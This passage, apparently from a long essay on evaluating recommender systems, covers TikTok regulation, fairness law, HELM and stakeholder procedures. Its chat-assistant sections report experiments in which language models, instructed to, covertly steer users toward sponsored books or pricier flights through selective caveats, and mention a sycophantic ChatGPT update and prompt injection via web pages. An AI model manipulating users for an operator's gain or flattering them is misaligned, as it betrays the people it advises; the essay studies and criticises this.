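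A metric that scores each video separately or averages across users cannot detect this kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos, and 2% of all the videos watched are about sadness. That average is the same whether each person saw two of them or 20 people saw nothing else. An evaluator has to look at the sequence of videos each person saw.

The Commission concluded that TikTok's own remedies do not work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This fits the evidence from Twitter that people often don't want the posts that engage them, but it may not stop every rabbit hole. A user who deliberately follows accounts about extreme dieting has told TikTok that she wants such videos.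 To protect her, the platform would also have to limit how often it shows them, against her stated wishes.

Martin also describes an internal review of TikTok's tests. The company had withheld from a control group, about 10% of its users, changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not establish that the missing changes caused his death. But it casts doubt on Milano and colleagues' classification of A/B testing as a risk to utility, because withholding a safety measure from children who have not agreed to an experiment also puts their rights at risk.

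The findings are provisional, and TikTok can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Commission's latest action under the DSA, on 3 December 2026, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It proposes checks on advertisers and better tools for reporting scams, but does not ask Meta to change how it ranks posts.

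### Compliance as a default criterion

The law mostly defines what is unacceptable. A candidate recommender would pass the group-fairness test on average if it picked qualified people at random, and would pass perfectly if it suggested nobody, because the rate for both groups would be 0%. Neither system would be useful to a recruiter. A platform can likewise disclose its parameters, offer a feed without profiling and keep its risks low while recommending videos that nobody enjoys. Some legal duties, such as those in the BBC's Charter, set positive aims, but these leave most of the choice of criteria open.

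A company may still treat compliance as sufficient, because completing a report is easier than showing that its recommendations are good. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In that report, TikTok gives one set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that covers extended use and social comparison as well as repeated exposure. It rates the risk "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after them.

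As Isola points out, the evidence for the lower rating includes how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok mainly counters rabbit holes by spreading out similar videos that don't break the rules. The number of removals is therefore not a valid measure of the risk, because it doesn't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also counts how many people adopt the tools for users instead of measuring the tools' effect, so adoption isn't a valid measure of the risk either. It also omits how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

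Isola proposes judging the measures by whether users get fewer and shorter runs of recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. Regulators would still have to decide which themes to count and how long a run is too long. If they published an exact limit, such as four similar videos in a row, a platform could show four, insert an unrelated video and then show four more. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent such gaming, but this leaves companies less certain of what the law requires.

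The wording of a rule can also allow minimal compliance. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement. If the final law requires no more than that, a platform could comply by adding one survey answer to its ranking formula with a tiny weight, leaving its feed almost unchanged.

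### Different countries, different limits

Legal limits vary by country, and a fairness test that is practical in one may not be in another. American employers have long collected data on their workers' race, while France tightly restricts statistics on ethnicity. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the rate for the group selected at the highest rate. EU equality law has no such general threshold, so a European court might find a system discriminatory even if it meets the American guideline.

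Laws can also conflict over what people may see. A recommender that hides posts about homosexuality could satisfy the authorities in one country and discriminate unlawfully in another. This is a reason not to equate "good" with "legal", since the same ranking would then be good in one country and bad in the other. More plausibly, a law can itself be wrong, and a limit deserves respect for the right it protects as well as for the penalty for breaking it. Elected lawmakers have a better claim than a product team to set limits for a whole society, but they can vote to violate a minority's rights. Constitutions and human rights treaties exist partly to prevent this.

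### The case for lighter regulation

Supporters of lighter rules argue that a large platform can afford a department for risk reports, but a small company with a better recommender may not be able to. They add that fixed duties can tie designers to methods that soon become outdated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the omnibus as following a "competitiveness and innovation logic", under which more companies can use simplified technical documentation. The European Commission argued for postponing the high-risk rules because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their August 2025 deadline, leaving companies uncertain how to comply.

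The TikTok case also raises a concern about power over social media, because the videos are legal and a regulator that can tell a platform to show fewer of them has some influence over what people read and watch. The law firm Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can find a design unlawful. This is a fair question, because experiments on feeds have found small effects on general well-being. Averages could miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people, but that makes it more important for the Commission to publish enough evidence for others to check.

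The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay, which is a lighter form of regulation. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Few people change their settings, so the objection is strong for any feature that harms people by default.

The best argument for lighter rules in recruitment is that people discriminate too. If the AI Act makes recommenders too expensive, recruiters may go back to searching by hand, and nobody will measure how fair those searches are. This is a good reason to keep the duties simple and to hold human recruiters to the same tests, but a weaker reason to remove the duties, because a woman whom the system never suggests does not know that a recruiter was looking and so cannot complain. A regulator could discover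 from the system's records that she was never suggested, but the AI Act will not require developers to build in record-keeping until December 2027.

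## Chat assistants: recommendation as advice

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, which runs on a language model, usually answers a request with a few suggestions and a reason for each, whereas a feed or a list of job candidates comes with little explanation. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and they ask it what to buy, among other things.

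A user tells a chat assistant what she needs, so it doesn't have to guess from her clicks. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of someone who wants a goofy costume for her dog. ChatGPT may consider price, reviews and ease of use, and may leave out clown costumes if she has said she dislikes clowns. She can correct a wrong guess in a sentence, and an assistant can ask about her budget before it suggests anything.

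A chat assistant also gives the shopper reasons for its recommendations, and those reasons can be false. She may rely on a claim like "This tent stays dry in heavy rain", whereas a tent's third place on a shopping page implies very little.

### What people expect of an adviser

A recommendation that comes as advice has to be good as advice, which requires at least four things.

| Requirement | For an assistant | For a ranked list |
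|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The item meets the need the user stated, including limits such as a budget | The items resemble what she chose before |
| Truthful reasons | The claims are true, and the assistant is as frank about one option as about another | Seldom applies, since most lists give no reasons |
| Disclosure | The user knows what the operator gains from the suggestion | Sponsored items carry a label |
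| Loyalty | Her interests decide which suitable item comes first | The operator may balance her interests against its own and other people's |

An assistant can meet the first three requirements but fail the fourth. Suppose a traveller wants to reach Lisbon before noon on Friday for under €300, and two flights qualify that are identical except in price, one at €140 and the other at €280. The assistant suggests the €280 flight because the airline pays a commission. That flight meets her stated need, and the assistant can truthfully say that it lands at eleven and disclose the commission. But a loyal adviser would have suggested the €140 flight.

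Professional advisers often have such duties by law. In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's finances, aims and experience, and must recommend only suitable products. Nobody has a similar general duty when recommending tents. A loyal adviser will also sometimes say that someone's old tent is good enough, although a shop makes no money from that advice.

### HELM: five dimensions and twelve experts

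Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, proposes a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models. (An older and better-known benchmark from Stanford has the same name.) It has five dimensions, each with four parts:

- Intent alignment covers whether the system meets the request, picks up unstated preferences and asks useful questions.
- Explanation quality covers whether its reasons are informative, personal, factually correct and helpful for deciding.
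- Interaction naturalness covers fluency, coherence, length and tone.
- Trust and transparency covers whether it admits uncertainty and limits, behaves consistently and names its sources.
- Fairness and diversity covers whether it serves demographic groups equally well and gives less popular items a chance.

Mehta wrote 847 scenarios, such as a request for a "date night movie", and recruited twelve experts, four each for films, books and restaurants, to rate the systems from 1 to 5. Three systems used language models: GPT-4, a version of LLaMA-3.1 trained on recommendation dialogues, and P5, an older model built for recommendation. All three are now well behind the best assistants. For comparison, Mehta included a conventional recommender that filled in explanation templates and a system that picked items at random.

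| System | Intent | Explanation | Interaction | Trust | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.35 | 3.89 | 3.12 | 3.91 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 3.91 | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.61 |
| P5 | 3.42 | 3.51 | 3.28 | 3.21 | 3.56 | 3.39 |
| Conventional | 3.24 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 3.52 | 3.48 | 3.08 |
| Random | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 2.34 | 3.91 | 2.36 |

GPT-4 came first on every criterion in the table except fairness, where it came last. The conventional system was slightly more accurate by the usual offline measure. Its top ten included a hit 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for GPT-4, so comparing the systems on accuracy alone would have missed most of the differences in the table.

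The most useful result is that the experts rated GPT-4's explanations as more faithful than the templates, at 4.02 against 3.78 out of 5, even though they were less accurate. An automatic check against the items' records found factual errors in 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations, while the templates were 97.1% accurate. If specialists in film or food prefer a fluent explanation to a correct one, ordinary users probably will too, and an evaluator who only asks people whether the reasons seem truthful will overrate a persuasive system.

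The ratings warrant some caution. Each expert judged 70 to 80 scenarios, for a total of 840 to 960 judgements, which is barely enough for each scenario to be rated once. Mehta reports high agreement between raters but doesn't say how many scenarios more than one expert rated.

HELM mostly assumes that its five dimensions are the right ones. Mehta takes them from earlier frameworks for user experience and trustworthy recommenders and correctly argues that accuracy does not capture them, but does not argue that they make a recommendation good or deserve equal weight. With equal weights, a pleasant tone counts as much as honesty. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product), which Mehta chose to stop strong dimensions from making up for weak ones. But they still can, since a system with four perfect scores and the lowest possible score for trust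 would get 3.62 and beat LLaMA-3.1.

None of HELM's twenty parts measures whether anyone paid for the recommendation. A system that favoured sponsors might lose a few marks for uneven exposure, but HELM doesn't measure whether a system puts its user's interests first.

### Experiments with sponsored suggestions

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when an assistant is disloyal. They had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to quality. People with a loyal adviser would therefore have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

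| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat model had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

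The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the assistant to persuade did. Disclosure barely helped, as the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with how the assistant was arguing.

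The models rarely invented facts. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to the unsponsored books. Those caveats were the tactic most closely associated with the choice of a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary the tactics experimentally. A fact-checker checking each sentence might have passed nearly all of these conversations, so a requirement for truthful reasons has to include equal frankness about the recommended item and its alternatives.

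Measuring satisfaction would not have revealed the problem either. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those the models had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but it is weak evidence because most people in every group took the dollar, so few can have wanted their book very much. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

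A single session cannot show whether people grow wary over time. A bad choice of book also does little harm, but the same behaviour can be expensive when the purchase is a flight. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. It also reports that the most effective short request a user could make was to ask for a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open models and to zero on two OpenAI models. This may work because a table makes it harder to leave out the price of the cheaper flight. But it protects only users who know to ask, which they would not need to do with a loyal adviser.

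### What the companies promise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans. In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence answers, that they are labeled and appear separately from the answer, and that advertisers never see the chats. OpenAI uses the topic of the conversation and past chats to choose advertisements, but excludes sensitive topics such as health and politics. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

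OpenAI says that product suggestions "are not ads". One version of its shopping help page adds that OpenAI's partnerships do not influence them, but another version lacks that assurance. The difference may be only editorial, but an adviser should disclose interests such as partnerships. OpenAI does disclose on the page that the first price a user sees may not be the lowest, and that a label such as "Budget-friendly" may only mean that reviewers often mention good value.

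Google has put advertisements into AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that they are spreading to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, and that Google promises to label the ads clearly. The labels may not always be clear enough. In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026), Barry Schwartz, who has covered search engines for years, writes that he could not tell from screenshots of one test whether the items under "All products" were sponsored.

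Anthropic has promised to carry no advertisements in its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude should act "unambiguously in our users' interests" and gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, but advertising would create a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic objects even to separate, labelled advertisements, because they reward a company for keeping people in conversation when the most helpful answer may be a short one.

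Anthropic's ad-free pledge is the closest any of the three comes to an adviser's standard, but it is also marketing. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) describes the accompanying television commercial, in which an AI therapist starts promoting a dating app. A company that sells subscriptions also has a reason to keep people coming back. OpenAI replies that advertising pays for free access, and Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

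The book experiment gives some support to OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers, since sponsored books gained little when the model described every book neutrally. But real advertisers can match their products to the conversation, whereas the experiment chose sponsored books at random. Outsiders also need a way to check that OpenAI keeps its promise to separate the two, such as changing which companies advertise and seeing whether the recommendations change when they repeat the same questions. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of the models and their instructions, and a mandatory separation of recommendation from commercial goals.

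### The case for a personal agent

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, argue instead for a recommender that belongs to the user. Their agent would keep a written description of her preferences, which she could read and edit, and a record of what it had already shown her. It would search the web for candidates and rank them against both documents. For example, instead of checking X for new research papers, she would get a digest from archives, blogs and forums.

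They argue that current platforms have to track people because they work out what a post is about, and who will like it, from the behaviour of millions of users. More users provide more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts still more users, until a few companies direct most people's attention. A language model can work from the post itself and from what the user says she wants, so it needs far less tracking, and a small company could run one. It could also be designed to satisfy her informed preferences instead of her impulses. If a suggestion puzzled her, she could ask for the reason and change the instructions.

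Lazar and colleagues cite some evidence that written profiles can predict preferences about as well as matrix factorisation, the method that did well in the Netflix contest. They admit that an agent's stated reasoning may not match how it reached a suggestion, and that the only way to find out whether such systems work is to build and test them. They make a good case for trying, but they cannot show that the agents would be loyal.

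Much depends on who runs the assistant. A written account of someone's hopes and weaknesses is worth more to a salesman than a list of their clicks, and OpenAI already uses past chats to select advertisements. Lazar and colleagues foresee that platforms will adopt language models while continuing to surveil users, and that agents could give technology companies even finer control over people's lives. They want users to control their own profiles and regulators to protect competition. Even if users own their agents, a seller can redirect them by hiding instructions in a web page. This is called prompt injection, and no current system is immune to it.

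Flattery is a subtler danger, because an agent that learns from a user's approval may learn to praise her plans and confirm her opinions, and she may rate it highly for doing so. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively agreeable. A system can learn to provoke approval just as it can learn to provoke clicks, so replacing clicks with conversation doesn't remove the problem. A good adviser sometimes has to tell a user that her business plan is poor or that an expensive camera won't improve her photographs.

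Loyalty to the user also leaves out the interests of item providers. A list of three suggestions includes fewer musicians or shops than a long feed, and language models tend to recommend what people already discuss online. In Mehta's tests, GPT-4's recommendations covered 12.4% of the catalogue, compared with 31.5% for the conventional system. Lazar and colleagues answer that users can tell an agent to look for variety. Some will, but users have little reason to notice the novelists they never hear about. An adviser's standard mainly concerns what is good for the person advised, so fairness to everyone else has to come from other sources, such as the law or an agreement with the providers.

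### Persuading people for a good cause

An assistant might also steer people towards something other than a sponsor's profit. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel. Each participant first stated her preferences, and the system found four items that matched them. Two of the four had an environmental advantage, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate. A language model wrote the explanations in one of four ways:

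- The first version mentioned only the participant's preferences.
- The second added the environmental fact plainly.
- The third framed the same fact to make it more appealing, much as "75% lean" sounds better than "25% fat".
- The fourth presented the greener option as what most people choose.

Plain disclosure had almost no effect on choices, although people liked those explanations better. With framing, 69% chose a greener item, and with the social norm, 67% did, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect appeared for both coffee and hotels.

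The plain version contained the same environmental fact, so the extra green choices under framing came from the wording. That looks uncomfortably like the book experiment, where the models also told people what others liked. But persuasion is not always bad advice. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking may choose her words for effect and still act in his interest.

By the adviser's standard, the greener hotels were suitable because they matched what the participants had asked for. But a message about what most guests choose is a factual claim, so an assistant needs evidence to make it honestly. If the greener hotel costs €30 more, the assistant should say so as clearly as it mentions the certificate.

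Disclosure and loyalty are harder to satisfy. Halimeh and colleagues did not mention sustainability beforehand, which is sensible in an experiment, but a working assistant should tell people that it promotes greener options. The book experiment suggests that disclosure need not eliminate the effect. Loyalty is not a problem if the user has asked for help living more sustainably. If she asked only for advice about a hotel, the operator is using that advice to pursue a public benefit. That may be justifiable, since pollution harms other people, but the operator has to defend it as a public policy and not as a service to her.

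One practical check, which Salvi and colleagues used, is to tell the user after she chooses how the assistant tried to influence her, then let her change her mind. A user who still keeps the greener hotel has at least accepted it knowing how the assistant influenced her choice.

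## A general procedure: from stakeholders to metrics to an overall judgement

To include the musicians, shops or job seekers whom an adviser's duties leave out, an evaluator has to find out who they are and what matters to them. Burke and colleagues propose a procedure for doing this with any recommender. Their paper grew out of a May 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Participants found too little guidance on evaluating a recommender for several groups at once. In their view, most earlier researchers either ignored the question of what stakeholders value or assumed an answer without stating it.

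### The four stages

The procedure is for evaluating a recommender that already exists:

1. Identify the stakeholders.
2. Find out what they value, and turn those values into goals.
3. Choose metrics for the goals, and ask the stakeholders to check them.
4. If necessary, combine the metrics into an overall judgement.

Evaluators can return to an earlier stage, for example when an interview reveals a group they had missed.

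The search for stakeholders begins with the platform operator, which knows its users and item providers, and whose lawyers know which regulators matter. People in those groups then identify others, as when a singer mentions the songwriter or a listener mentions a concert venue. This approach is practical, but it gives the operator a lot of influence over who takes part, and a company that underpays songwriters has little reason to mention them. Burke and colleagues partly guard against this by also searching earlier research for groups that the operator's market research may have missed.

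Interviews, surveys and workshops then bring out people's values. Burke and colleagues suggest starting with values such as profit, privacy, tradition and environmental sustainability. They also recommend a risk analysis, since bad recommendations may harm some groups much more than others.

In the third stage, stakeholders check whether each metric represents their goal and whether it separates results they find useful from those they don't. This check is worthwhile because designers and users often understand a goal differently. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a study by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' perceptions of a recommender's objectives differed substantially from what the system optimised. Many metrics will also need new data, because the usual datasets contain little about anyone except users.

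*D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) describes a similar procedure that a Slovak research project carried out with an e-commerce company. Participants rated 31 values from one to five, and the researchers built workshop scenarios around each group's ten highest-rated values. Business staff stressed the company's goals, outside stakeholders stressed users and society, and developers preferred values they could serve with a technical solution.

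The project produced a checklist of 23 features, which Kompan applied to Booking.com and the Slovak online shop Martinus. Nine answers for Booking.com and seven for Martinus were "N/A". For both sites, the items marked "N/A" included whether the recommender avoids using sensitive information to profile people and whether it leaves out paid content that conflicts with users' interests. Kompan notes that some items require inside knowledge of a platform. An outsider can easily see whether a site has a "more like this" button, but that is much less important than how the recommender handles sensitive information or paid content.

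### New listeners for a newcomer and a star

Burke and colleagues work through one metric for musicians, who often want to build an audience. An artist's existing audience, A, is everyone who played the artist's songs more than a set number of times in the past month. The number of new listeners, n, counts people outside that audience who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. The metric divides one by the other:

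m = n/|A|

The vertical bars mean the number of people in A. Here are invented figures for two artists:

| | Newcomer | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Existing audience | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| New listeners | 100 | 100,000 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The star reached a thousand times as many new people as the newcomer, but her score is a tenth of the newcomer's. This makes sense if the goal is to help artists grow, because 100 new listeners could change the newcomer's career, while most people who might like the star have already heard of her. The score would make less sense as a measure of how many people discovered music they enjoy.

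The division also causes odd results. An artist with no audience yet has no score, because the denominator is zero, although that artist needs the recommender most. If half the newcomer's fans lose interest and the number of new listeners stays at 100, m doubles to 1.0. Raising the number of plays that makes someone a fan has a similar effect, because it shrinks the audience and the people it removes can then count as "new" listeners, even though they have played the artist for months.

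Burke and colleagues call the metric speculative and acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that an audience is growing. A listener may finish a song because it came up on a playlist while she was cooking. They suggest other signs of interest, such as playing a second song by the artist or adding one to a playlist. Using these signs would partly address the complaint of Dutch musicians that they got huge numbers of plays but no followers. It would also give artists less reason to write short songs, which people are more likely to finish.

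### Recommendations and grades

In another example, a platform recommends course material to secondary school students, whose goal is to pass. Burke and colleagues count the recommendations a student accepts during a semester, n, and all her interactions with the platform, k. They describe p as the proportion of accepted recommendations among all interactions and correlate it with students' final grades.

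That proportion should be n/k, but both the preprint and the published version give p = k/n. If Ana accepts 50 recommendations in 100 interactions and Ben accepts 20 in 100, their proportions are 0.5 and 0.2, but the printed formula gives 2 for Ana and 5 for Ben. The formula reverses the order of the students, so if those who followed more recommendations got better grades, the correlation would generally be negative and the recommender would look harmful.

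Even with the right formula, a positive correlation would not show that the recommendations helped. Conscientious students may follow more recommendations and also get better grades, which they would have got anyway. The correlation could also be negative even though the recommendations helped. If the platform recommends extra exercises mainly to struggling students, those who accept the most may still have the lowest grades. A school could test whether the recommendations help by giving them to a random half of its classes for a semester and giving the rest a teacher's standard reading list.

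Grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. Burke and colleagues concede that a student's understanding may improve in ways that are harder to measure, but note that researchers commonly equate educational value with the final grade.

Asking students to validate the metric would probably not uncover these problems. A student can confirm that grades matter to her, but she has no special insight into whether a correlation measures the effect of a recommendation. The third stage therefore also needs someone who knows how to test cause and effect.

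### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose a music service has two versions of its recommender, each scored from 0 to 1 on relevance to listeners and on the exposure it gives to lesser-known artists. System A scores 0.80 for relevance and 0.30 for exposure, while system B scores 0.70 and 0.50. An auditor can report all four numbers, which Burke and colleagues consider sufficient for some purposes. The operator, however, has to choose one system, and Burke and colleagues describe four ways to do so.

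The simplest is a weighted sum. If relevance gets a weight of w and exposure gets the rest, the totals are:

A: 0.80w + 0.30(1 − w)

B: 0.70w + 0.50(1 − w)

A wins if 0.10w is greater than 0.20(1 − w), that is, if relevance gets more than two thirds of the weight. But this threshold depends on the scales. Suppose 0.50 is the highest exposure score any system could achieve, and the operator rescales exposure so that this maximum becomes 1. The exposure scores are now 0.60 and 1.00, and A wins only if relevance gets more than 80% of the weight. An operator that gives relevance 75% would choose A on the old scale and B on the new one, although neither system has changed. Saying that relevance matters three times as much as exposure therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much exposure is worth a given loss of relevance.

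Another way is to turn one metric into a constraint. A minimum of 0.40 on exposure rules out A and selects B, however relevant A's recommendations are. Minimums suit requirements that must not be traded off, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring. For other goals, the minimum needs its own justification, since lowering it to 0.30 would let both systems pass and A win on relevance, while raising it to 0.60 would rule out both.

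A constraint that seems to protect users may be there to increase profit. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that picks the most profitable items from those with a high enough predicted rating. With a minimum of 4.9, it has few items to choose from, and with a minimum of 3.0, users reject many of its suggestions. Profit is highest at 4.5, so the system uses that minimum, and users get fairly relevant items only because irrelevant ones would not sell.

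A third method measures how far each system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable results where no score can rise without another falling. If A and B are both on the frontier, both distances are zero and the method cannot rank one above the other.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, avoid this by measuring the distance to one particular point on the frontier. They use test data to estimate which combinations of relevance and fairness are achievable. A setting called α then picks the target point, from 0 for the most relevant end of the frontier to 1 for the fairest. Suppose two possible targets for the music service are as follows:

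| Target | A's distance | B's distance | Closer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance 1.00, exposure 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 | A |
| Relevance 0.80, exposure 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | B |

The evaluator still decides how much each quality matters, now by choosing α. The distance measure also affects the result. The table uses straight-line distance, but if the evaluator instead adds up each system's shortfalls on the two scores, A is 0.40 from the first target and B is 0.30, so B ranks higher. Rampisela and colleagues show that adding the shortfalls ranks systems in the same order as a plain average of their scores.

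They prefer straight-line distance because a plain average tends to follow whichever score varies more between systems. In their tests with artificial recommendations based on six real datasets, the two methods disagreed about the best system in about 74% of comparisons, so the choice of method matters in practice. The tests don't show that the average was wrong in those cases, because they had no independent standard for which system was better.

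The last method is to learn the trade-off from people's judgements. Experts compare pairs of systems' scores and say which system is better overall, and software fits a rule to their answers. If an expert who judges by weighted sums prefers B to A, she gives relevance less than two thirds of the weight. If she also prefers A to a system C that scores 0.60 on both criteria, she gives it more than 60%, so two answers have narrowed the weight to between 60% and 67%. But this method only recovers the expert's own view, and someone still has to justify choosing her rather than a musician.

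Stakeholders could also vote on the systems, just as participants in the food rescue project used a Borda count to vote on charities. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which proposes a framework for matching people to jobs, recommends comparing several voting methods because they can produce different results. *Fair Agents* (2026) proposes having AI agents represent the stakeholders, with each agent given measurable objectives based on its group's values. Agents could compare far more options than a committee could, but people would still have to choose each agent's objectives and decide how to combine the agents' rankings.

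Evaluators have usually combined some scores across users before they reach this stage. A's relevance score of 0.80 might be an average of 0.90 for four fifths of listeners and 0.40 for the rest, while B scores 0.70 for everyone. A has the higher average, but the worst-served listeners are much better off with B. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) argues that any method of summarising results across people rests on a normative claim about whose needs matter and how much. Evaluators who average by habit are therefore making such a claim without defending it.

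### Dividing a hundred points

In the NORMalize exercise by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, participants set priorities directly. Each member of a group speaks for a stakeholder. The group first looks for conflicts and side effects, such as whether protecting free speech might allow more hate speech. It then divides 100 points among values and discusses what a recommender with those priorities would look like.

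If a group gives relevance 60 points and artist exposure 40, and uses the points as weights on the original scales, it chooses system B. With 70 and 30, it chooses system A. Few people could explain why they gave relevance 60 points rather than 70, so the final discussion may be more useful than the numbers. If participants dislike the system chosen using their points, they have a reason to reconsider either the points or their reaction. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases reflective equilibrium.

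The result also depends on which groups have a seat. Suppose five members each secure 20 of the 100 points for the value they represent. If the organisers replace the music industry's single seat with one for artists and one for record labels, the industry's share rises to about 33 points. The participants are only playing these roles, and a researcher who speaks for songwriters may not know what songwriters would give up.

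### What stakeholders' values can justify

The claim that artists value new listeners is descriptive, while the claim that recommendations are good if they bring artists new listeners is normative. People can value worthless or harmful things, as those who fought duels over insults did. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that they ought to desire it.

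The four-stage procedure needs some way to get from what people value to what is valuable, and Burke and colleagues do not spell one out. There seem to be three possibilities, although this division is not one that they or the other works on recommenders make:

- Valuing something may make it good for the person who values it.
- People's values may be evidence of what is good.
- Giving people's values a say may make a decision legitimate, whether or not it is the best one.

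Suppose the students on the school platform say they value passing above all, and ask it to recommend only old exam papers.

If what is good for a person is whatever she values, the exam papers are good for these students because the students want them. This view is plausible for matters of taste. If a listener loves sea shanties, no expert needs to confirm that they are good for her. It is less plausible for the students, who may regret in a year that they can pass chemistry exams but don't understand chemistry. A defender can appeal to what the students would want if they were better informed, but then what they say they want no longer settles what is good for them.

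This view also covers only what is good for the person doing the valuing. A musician may value having the service bury his rivals' songs. Even if that would be good for him, it gives the service no reason to think the resulting recommendations are good overall.

If values are evidence, the gap remains, and people's answers help to cross it as witnesses help to establish what happened. The students can reliably report how much depends on the exam and how anxious they are about it, but they are less reliable about how people learn chemistry, so on that question the school should give more weight to teachers and to experiments on learning. Evaluators would also have to check whether the answers are independent, because twenty students who repeat their tutor's opinion provide little more evidence than the tutor does.

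If the aim is instead legitimacy, the question is whether the school has the right to impose its criteria on the students. A fair vote can give it that right, much as an elected government has the right to pass an unwise budget. But as with the votes on food donations, the result would not show that the majority was right, so the exam papers might still have little educational value.

These possibilities have different practical consequences.

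| What values are for | Whom to ask | What could override their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Making something good for a person | That person, about her own life | What she would want if better informed |
| Providing evidence | People who know the most about the matter | Better evidence |
| Making a decision legitimate | Everyone it affects, or representatives they accept | Other people's rights, or flaws in the process |

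Burke and colleagues suggest that interviewers can stop once new participants raise no new values or goals. That is reasonable for gathering evidence, but it would be a poor reason to deny someone a vote, since people keep the right to vote even if they agree with earlier voters. The NORMalize exercise can similarly produce useful arguments, but the real stakeholders are absent, so it cannot make an operator's decision legitimate.

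Parts of Burke and colleagues' paper fit each possibility. They treat some values as a matter of what benefits a particular group, and they want representative samples, as someone gathering evidence would. They also write that values in public settings take shape through deliberation, and they point to theories of democracy that deal with legitimacy and unequal power. But they leave to future research the question of governance, meaning who has an effective say in how a recommender operates. Until stakeholders have such a say, an operator following the procedure only consults them and still makes the decisions.

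### Recommenders and welfare economics

The idea that people's preferences determine what is good for them has a long history in economics. Milano and colleagues conclude that designers and theorists of multistakeholder recommenders follow the methods of neoclassical welfare economics, which generally equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her preferences and infers those preferences from her choices. They adopt this approach in order to examine it, but don't endorse it as the only correct one.

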